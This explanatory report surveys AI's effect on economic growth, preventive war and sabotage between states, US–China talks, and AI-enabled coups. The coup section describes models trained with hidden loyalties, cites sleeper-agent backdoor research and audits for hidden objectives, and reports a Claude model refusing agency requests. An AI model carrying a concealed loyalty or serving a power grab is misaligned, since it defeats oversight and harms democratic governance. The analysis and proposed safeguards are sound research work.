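Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided he should have based his estimate on the more powerful AI that would exist after an intelligence explosion, which makes monthly doubling more plausible, but he still thought the company would probably fail. It would also have to keep its government from intervening throughout, and officials could see the factories being built.

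### Economists who expect no explosion

Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, and gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent.

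Growth of 3.5 per cent would make the American economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 per cent. If growth elsewhere were unchanged, that would raise an American share of 25 per cent of the world economy to about 29 per cent. The economists' reasons for not forecasting faster growth included slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants. But they were forecasting unprecedented conditions, and their scenario falls short of superintelligence.

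The main theoretical reason for doubt is what economists call weak links. If making something takes many different tasks, the slowest ones limit total output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine in 2018. Farming used to be about half of the economy, but as it became more productive, food got cheap and farming's share fell to a couple of per cent. Most spending moved to things that machines hadn't made cheap.

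Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. (This is Charles Jones, a different economist.) Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of some kinds of work that now account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is zero, no substitution is possible, just as extra engines don't help a car with no wheels. If σ is 1 or above, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited.

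Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of American output. The table shows what would happen if AI did all of it without limit. The last column is a further calculation that assumes the United States starts with 25 per cent of world output and no other country gains anything.

| σ | American output multiplied by | American share of world output |
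|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 53% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, unlimited artificial brainpower without robots would leave the United States far below half of world output. At 0.75, it would bring the country just past half, even without faster research.

They also model what happens as automation spreads and speeds up research. If automation continues at the pace of the private economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes explosive by about 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. So weak links delay an explosion in this model but don't necessarily prevent one.

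These results depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and decade, a method they call "heroic". For private business, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Other models give much faster growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy where AI does all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, output heads towards infinity within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones does, and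 so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

Benjamin Jones considers annual growth of 30 per cent very unlikely. It would make people hundreds of times richer within 25 years, and they would have to replace most of their equipment and infrastructure repeatedly, which owners of the old equipment would resist. Research might also have to wait for experiments, such as those that need a larger particle collider. Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 per cent growth on similar grounds. He adds that expert AI advice on medicine, law or business could reach everyone without much new infrastructure. That could produce a large one-off gain, but advice alone can't keep an economy doubling.

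Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) that breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. If every essential task can hold up all the others, a rival could slow a leading country's whole economy by sabotaging one task or refusing to sell one kind of machine.

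### Which measurements would tell the views apart?

Economic growth itself would be a poor early signal. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, a future with explosive growth and one with permanent human bottlenecks look the same for about 75 years. It would be better to watch how quickly machines take over the work that people still do. In the case where people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero, Jones and Tonetti's condition for explosive growth is roughly that this number exceeds 1:

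$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g}$$

x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, h is how fast people improve at their own tasks (0.5 per cent a year), and g is how fast total output grows at the start (3 per cent). With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.7 per cent, the rate in the slower version, Φ is just under 1. With x at 4 per cent, as in the computer version, it is about 2. The threshold is about 1.75 per cent, so even the slower version is very close to it. But an economy only slightly above the threshold would take many decades to explode.

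Capital's share of income should approach 100 per cent if machines are taking over every essential task. If some tasks always need people, the share should eventually fall, because what machines make will become so cheap. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, it rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. That fits a takeover of every task better, but the share was 35 per cent in 1950, so the recent rise could be temporary.

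Data on prices and spending can help to estimate σ. When AI makes legal research far cheaper, for example, clients might buy so much more that their total spending on it rises, which would suggest a higher σ than Jones and Tonetti use. Or their total spending might fall, as happened with corn.

Whether one country could pull away also depends on how long robot factories take to double their own capacity and how long a rival takes to copy them. If copying takes six months, the leader will be only about 1.4 times as large as an otherwise equal rival when capacity doubles every year, but 64 times as large when it doubles every month.

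## What would rivals do before the advantage became decisive?

For months or years before a country's advantage became decisive, its rivals could still hurt it, and they might see this period as their last chance to act. They could start a preventive war (a war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later), sabotage the leading country's AI projects, or bargain for guarantees.

### Why a promise might not be enough

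Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won, so fighting is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10). They have no reason to fight, because an equal split gives them 50 each.

Now suppose that superintelligence will soon raise A's chance of winning to 95 per cent. Fighting would then be worth −5 to B (5 minus 10), so A could demand everything and B would give in. B foresees this, so it expects 40 if it fights today and nothing if it waits.

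A would promise B an equal share, since 50 is also better for A than the 40 it would get from war today. But A will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger, and B knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* helped make it a standard explanation of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Robert Powell gave the classic example in 2006 of bargaining that fails because power is shifting, even though both sides know everything about each other.

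A could try to compensate B while B was still strong, by handing over territory or AI chips. But a decisive advantage would let A take them back.

States have been tempted by preventive attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

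### A mistaken belief can start a war

B decides whether to attack based on what it expects superintelligence to do for A. If B expects it to give A a decisive advantage, B has the same reason to attack even if that expectation is wrong. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, but they worry that fear of one could be enough to provoke an attack. Their term for what rivals would fear most is "trampling", where the leader uses its advantage to end its rivals' existence as independent states.

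Mistakes are likely because AI is hard to measure from outside. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which was ahead. One might also have lost control of its computers to a cyberattack without knowing it.

A rival might also mistake a company's work for a government plan. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed every human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. And some Americans have openly said they want to dominate. Amodei, for example, looked forward in his essay to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

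### The Manhattan Trap

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the case for racing to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous, but it doesn't try to show that either is true.

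Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, they reason, only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power and also undermined nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, rivals would keep up or have time to interfere. But rivals would risk a war to prevent a sudden leap that neutralized their nuclear weapons, and the greater the advantage at stake, the more reason they would have to attack whoever was about to gain it.

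Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rivals don't realise what superintelligence would mean. This contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- The project stays secret, which is probably impossible for something so large.
- The rivals think they can win the race themselves. But then the race is close, and the leader might lose it.

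A rival has a reason to keep racing instead of attacking if it is one month behind and can hope to win, but not if it is two years behind and has no such hope. This creates a problem for American policy, because chip export controls that lengthen the American lead make an American victory more likely but also give China more reason to stop the race by other means.

A state that wins the race could also lose control of the system it builds. A system able to defeat any army could presumably defeat that state's own, and a rushed project would leave less time to make it safe. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other shows it too, and races only if it expects the other to race. The payoffs below are invented to show how this works.

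| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that your rival holds back is q, restraint is worth 1 + 3q on average and racing is worth 2 + q. Restraint is better when q is above one half, so inspections that made each side more confident that the other was holding back could end the race. But if winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3q, which is always more than 1 + 3q. The trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do.

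A lot depends on whether leaders think winning alone is worse than both sides holding back. A leader who feared war and doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence would think so, but one who was confident of controlling it, or who wanted supremacy for its own sake, might not. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, which leaves out the second kind of leader.

They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to check. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to automating AI research also sell AI to the public.

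### Would one nuclear power attack another over AI?

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI programme to stop it. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country, since the United States and China lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless from the outside.

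RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lauren Hoak make the sceptical case at greater length in their 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Patell and Guest compare writers on preventive conflict, and rate Burdette and colleagues as expecting it least and Hendrycks and colleagues as expecting it most.

Still, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. But by then there would be little time to decide. If AI had made research ten times faster, the rival would make as much progress during a two-month debate as used to take 20 months.

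A rival might also start with a small attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could hit data centres or chip factories with malware or conventional weapons, hoping the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. That hope makes such an attack more tempting than a nuclear strike, but the rival could easily misjudge how the United States would respond.

Taiwan is perhaps the most likely place for AI to contribute to a war. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. A war over Taiwan could start even if no one believed in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

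### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, think rivals would usually choose sabotage over war. They predict a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

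"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly aggressive steps that rivals could take. The first is spying on a project. The second is covert sabotage, such as bribing or blackmailing insiders to tamper with training data, or hacking chips so that they fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres. The last step is threatening targets unrelated to AI.

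"Superintelligence Strategy" argued in March 2025 that MAIM already described the situation between the AI superpowers, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is hard. A data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars.

That cost may not deter anyone for long, since the big American cloud companies already spend that much in a year. The delay is a better reason not to build underground, because a project that spent extra years on construction could lose its lead.

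Hendrycks and colleagues do think the standoff would need maintenance. Their suggestions include:

- making sure that each side knows how the other would respond, and to what;
- building data centres far from cities;
- agreeing not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences;
- letting rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules.

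They see the standoff as a way to buy time for such arrangements, not as something that should last for decades.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Several critics have doubts about MAIM. Rendall and colleagues cite David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who set out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. They also cite a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's post *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*.

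Rivals have to know about a project before they can sabotage it. Large data centres are easy to see from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But satellite images don't show whether chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next AI. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of a country's computing power, which could mean intrusive inspections.

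Rivals also have to decide when to act. What counts as a "destabilising AI project" is a matter of opinion, unlike an incoming nuclear missile, which is unmistakable. The obvious threshold is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs entirely without people. But AI has been taking over research gradually, so a government that waited for that point might act too late, while one that struck when AI did half the work might start a war over an ordinary product.

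American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States, so rivals are able to cause damage. But even successful sabotage may only delay a project, because engineers can repair a cooling system and restart training from a saved copy.

Suppose each attack delays the leader by three months and the attacker then needs six months to find another way in. The leader makes six months of progress every nine months, two thirds of its normal speed. A rival that started seven months behind and kept working at full speed would catch up in 21 months, because the leader would make only 14 months of progress in that time. Sabotage could therefore preserve a balance between two rivals without stopping either. If the leader retaliated in kind, the rival would slow down too.

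Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. A training run that fails because of hidden sabotage looks much like one that fails because of a bug, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend such attacks to avoid a diplomatic crisis. But a government that blames a bug doesn't learn that continuing is dangerous. If the attacker reveals how it got in, the target can fix the flaw, so the attacker can't easily threaten to use the same method again.

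The worst outcome would be sabotage that led to war. Under mutual assured destruction, each side only has to threaten, and if the threat works, nobody fires. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might require a state to attack, perhaps repeatedly, a rival that hasn't used force. The rival might take an attack on a power plant as the start of a larger attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. But if cyberattacks failed, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, and the arguments of sceptics about preventive war matter most in that case. If they are right that nuclear powers won't bomb each other's data centres, the world is safer, but the threats in the top half of the MAIM ladder are bluffs.

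American companies have kept building larger data centres since the paper appeared. Perhaps nobody yet thinks they are close to a decisive advantage, or perhaps the threat doesn't deter them.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

In another 2025 piece, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of earning trust. They suggest that the United States could show rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if it could. They argue that this would be in its own interest, because a war with China would be terrible for the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

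Reassurance faces two difficulties, which Patell and Guest call power shift and type shift. Power shift means that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial once superintelligence has made that country far richer and stronger. Type shift means that a country's intentions can change, because a new government takes office or overwhelming power tempts the same leaders.

They set out both in a simple game. State A is developing superintelligence and knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B doesn't. A makes a pledge, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. If A uses it, B loses V_B, which is larger than c. An aggressive A gains V_D from using it, while a restrained A gains nothing. If A breaks its pledge, it suffers a penalty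 m, such as damage to its reputation.

An aggressive A compares the gain with the penalty, so the pledge restrains it only if

$$m \ge V_D$$

If A values world domination at 1,000 and loses only 50 from a ruined reputation, the pledge is useless. The penalty may also shrink just when B needs it most, because other countries can punish a broken promise only if A still needs something from them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the United States gained from it.

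Spending money up front doesn't solve this. If A destroys something worth 5 to show good faith, it loses 5 whether or not it later attacks B, so the loss can't affect that decision. An aggressive state would also pay to avoid a preventive war and attack later. B therefore learns nothing about A's intentions from the payment.

The second result covers changes of intent. Let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it has its advantage. If B waits, its expected loss is p × V_B, and if it fights, it loses c. B therefore holds back only if

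$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

With c = 10 and V_B = 100, B tolerates at most a 10 per cent chance that A changes its mind. If A has a 3 per cent chance of changing its mind each year, the cumulative chance passes 10 per cent in the fourth year (1 − 0.97⁴ is about 11.5 per cent), within the length of one American presidential term.

The two results are consistent only if p is defined slightly more narrowly, as the chance that A comes to want the prize more than it fears the penalty. A penalty larger than the gain would restrain even an aggressive government, so B wouldn't need to worry about changes of intent at all.

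The 10 per cent limit also assumes B is certain that A will get a decisive advantage. If B sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that A would get it first, its expected loss from waiting falls to a quarter of what it would be under certainty. B would then tolerate up to a 40 per cent chance that A turns aggressive. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty more realistic, and it is their main reason for thinking imperfect reassurance might be enough.

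Another simplification in the model is that a preventive war always works. If it succeeds only with probability s, B has reason to act when p is above c/(s × V_B). The table applies this formula to some invented costs, with V_B still at 100.

| What B does | Cost c | Chance of success s | B acts if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| War that always works | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| War that works half the time | 10 | 50% | 20% |
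| War that probably turns nuclear | 80 | 50% | never (160%) |
| Cheap sabotage | 1 | 25% | 4% |

On these numbers, B would turn to sabotage long before war, even though sabotage usually fails. It would never start a war it expected to turn nuclear. So Burdette and colleagues can be right that preventive war is unlikely, and Hendrycks and colleagues can also be right that sabotage is likely. But B might misjudge the consequences of sabotage, and its rival might respond with missiles.

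### Guarantees stronger than a pledge

A more reliable approach would be to make trampling impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States could build AI that refuses to help design weapons for a first strike, whoever gives the order. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with the model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no second, secret model. Even an AI that refused all military work could make scientific discoveries that a weapons designer could use, or help build a successor without the same limits.

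Weapons could have limits too. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only when their owner is under attack. But a government planning a first strike would try to trick its own weapons into detecting an attack. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only needs to detect its location.

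They also consider hostages, which are assets a country could lose if it attacked a rival. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. To prevent this, the United States would have to seize the chips at the same time as it attacked. Other assets might lose their value in a world of superintelligent abundance, so Patell and Guest suggest using famous historical artefacts, which would stay scarce.

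No government seems likely to accept such terms soon, as they admit. Their more modest proposals include appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. The wording of a law on first strikes would matter, because an attack by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. One failed bill from 2014 would have covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week.

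Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly published strict rules for AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that the United States would soon have such weapons.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the two governments became more formal in the autumn of 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations in September. After Trump and Xi met later that month, the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) calls the November meeting the dialogue's "next exchange".

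US Treasury Secretary Bessent told an American audience in November that the AI dialogue with China now existed. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

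Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue's working exchange, which was due by November.

The main result Bessent announced from Shenzhen was the understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, but his wording was narrower in places. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which does not rule out autonomy in smaller ones. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

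Most of this is what Patell and Guest call cheap talk, meaning statements that reveal little because a government can make them whether or not it is sincere. They still see value in regular contact, because it lets each side check whether the other's intentions are changing and lets them negotiate stronger commitments. A warning channel could also keep an accident from looking like an attack. If a Chinese data centre failed, for example, American officials could quickly deny sabotage, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them.

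None of these steps limits how far ahead either country may get. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Even if China's leaders believe the statements about human control, they could still fear what Americans would do with that lead.

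## Who would hold the power: the state, its leader, a company or the AI itself?

When China's leaders worry about what Americans would do with superintelligence, they are worrying about people with very different aims. Particular people would give the system its orders, such as the president, a general, the head of a company or a few engineers with the right access. If one of them turned it against the others, the United States could become the most powerful country in history while most Americans lost any say in its government.

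Talk of "national power" therefore takes for granted that the state would hold the power, rather than its leader, a company or the AI itself. Amodei's hope that democracies will gain military superiority, for example, assumes that they will still be democracies when they have it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce something that can be taxed. All of them can refuse, stall, leak or leave. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days.

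Refusal works only if enough people refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so the government jailed him and used other commanders. But a ruler can't be sure how many people will refuse, and that uncertainty restrains him. Officials can also resist without refusing outright. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson says that if a president ordered mass surveillance that might be illegal, officials would probably delay it and question its legality.

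Rulers' need for taxes is a slower check on their power. English kings had to call parliaments when they needed money, and governments that depend on taxing their people's work have a reason to keep those people healthy and educated. Many political scientists think oil wealth helps authoritarian rulers stay in power because it makes them less dependent on taxes, and income from AI might have the same effect. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so courts, parties and political habits matter too.

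AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would weaken all these checks at once. Suppose a plot needs 100 helpers, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 100 go along is 13 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten helpers, that chance rises to 82 per cent.

AI soldiers would also decide less independently than human soldiers whether to refuse an order. Copies of the same model tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so an AI army might refuse or obey as a whole. Whoever trained the model would largely have determined its response in advance.

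### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson later discussed the paper at length with Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025).

The simplest way for a leader to seize power is to replace people with AI that is loyal to him instead of to the law. A president could do this gradually and give respectable reasons for each step, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival's army. By the time he gave an illegal order, few people would be left to refuse it.

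A second method is to hide the loyalty. The head of an AI company could train a model that serves customers well but is secretly loyal to him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army deploys them. The plotters might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Once AI systems do most AI research, a model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to its successors.

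Researchers have already produced a crude version of such a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But these models reacted to a simple trigger. A model that had to recognise a good moment for a coup, without instructions, would be much harder to build and to test in secret.

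The last method is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government could have the only AI far better than humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They could run millions of copies while everyone else, including the rest of the government, used older models.

Davidson told Gultasli that outsiders might not notice this happening. An intelligence explosion based on better software would need no new chips or data centres, and a company might keep its best models for its own research instead of selling them. He fears that a few hundred or a few thousand people could end up controlling an enormously powerful technology.

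Each method could serve different people, as in these examples:

| | Head of state | Military or security official | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Openly loyal AI workforce** | Orders AI police and officials to ignore a court or an election result | Uses AI units that answer to him to detain the government | Replaces staff who might object or leak |
| **Hidden loyalty** | Pressures a developer to add one before a new government takes office | Has an insider tamper with a model the army is about to buy | Trains it into a model that the government then uses |
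| **Exclusive access** | Takes over the leading project in an emergency | Controls the classified version and limits what elected leaders learn | Keeps the best model secret and uses it to gain money and influence |

A coup at home might require much less capability than domination abroad. A president already commands the army, and his own citizens have no nuclear weapons to deter him, so he doesn't have to find hidden submarines or build a missile shield. A country could therefore fall under one person's control well before it could dominate its rivals. A company head starts in a weaker position, because he has no army and depends on a state that can cut off his electricity and arrest him.

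The main reason for doubt is that this could take a long time. Armies will depend on human soldiers for years after AI becomes clever enough to replace them, and in that time legislators could notice the change and object. Exclusive access also requires a large lead. If the best companies are only months apart, someone who misuses the best model will face defenders with models nearly as good.

Successful coups are also extremely rare in rich, long-established democracies. This is somewhat reassuring, but plotters have always needed a lot of human help. If AI removes that need, the historical record will be a less reliable guide to the future.

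### Would safeguards work?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to write and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to limit their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

A rule that AI must never help with a coup would be hard to apply, because leaders who seize power usually claim that the law is on their side, citing a disputed election or an emergency. The rule would offer no protection if the AI accepted whatever its commander's lawyers told it, but an army would have little use for an AI that refused every order of disputed legality. The AI could wait for a court to rule, if the court was still free to do so. If companies wrote these rules by themselves, they would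 gain some control over what elected governments could do.

Checking for hidden loyalties has had some success. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. Outside auditors would therefore probably need deep access to a company's most valuable secrets. They would also have to confirm that the army was using the model they had checked.

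Sharing the best systems conflicts with keeping them away from criminals and spies. Davidson gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back because it was so good at hacking. Restricting such a model protects the public from hackers but leaves its power with fewer people. A compromise would be to let legislators, courts and inspectors use the best models under supervision, without giving them copies.

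*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them before an intelligence explosion, because someone who already has overwhelming power has little reason to give any of it up. The paper also proposes spreading data centres and parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many people within each country.

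A government that buys from several suppliers is protected against a hidden loyalty in any one company's model, since a plotter would have to corrupt several companies. This works only while several good suppliers exist and the government is willing to use them.

### The White House and the AI companies

American companies and the federal government each have partial control of American AI in 2026. The companies own the leading models and employ the people who understand them. The government is a large customer, can regulate the companies and controls their exports.

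On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. As reported, its promises come from the companies, which might make it harder for a company head to misuse AI but does nothing to stop a president from doing so.

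Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Trump as saying the group will report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and his chief of staff.

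The group appears to have less power than its name suggests. It is meant to coordinate federal agencies, and it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing powers. The group doesn't run any laboratories, but it brings intelligence, defence technology and federal staffing together under officials who answer to one man, and a president planning a coup would want loyal AI in those areas.

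The government also wants to see new models early. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes a June order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. Early access would help officials keep up with the companies, but a company that used its best model only internally would have no release date, so the 30-day period would not apply.

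### The Pentagon against Anthropic

A contract dispute has tested how far the government can push an AI company. Anthropic insisted on limits to the government's use of its Claude models. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use them for autonomous weapons and surveillance. On 3 March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to exclude its products from the department's contracts.

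Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a California court ruled against the government in the first case, finding that the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in the second case, by two votes to one.

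The California and Washington cases had different results because they involved different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Washington one covers "any person". The Washington majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It also found that the ban was a response to the contract term Anthropic had refused, not to the company's public statements about AI safety.

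The government cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that an operation the department might carry out would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court thought that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

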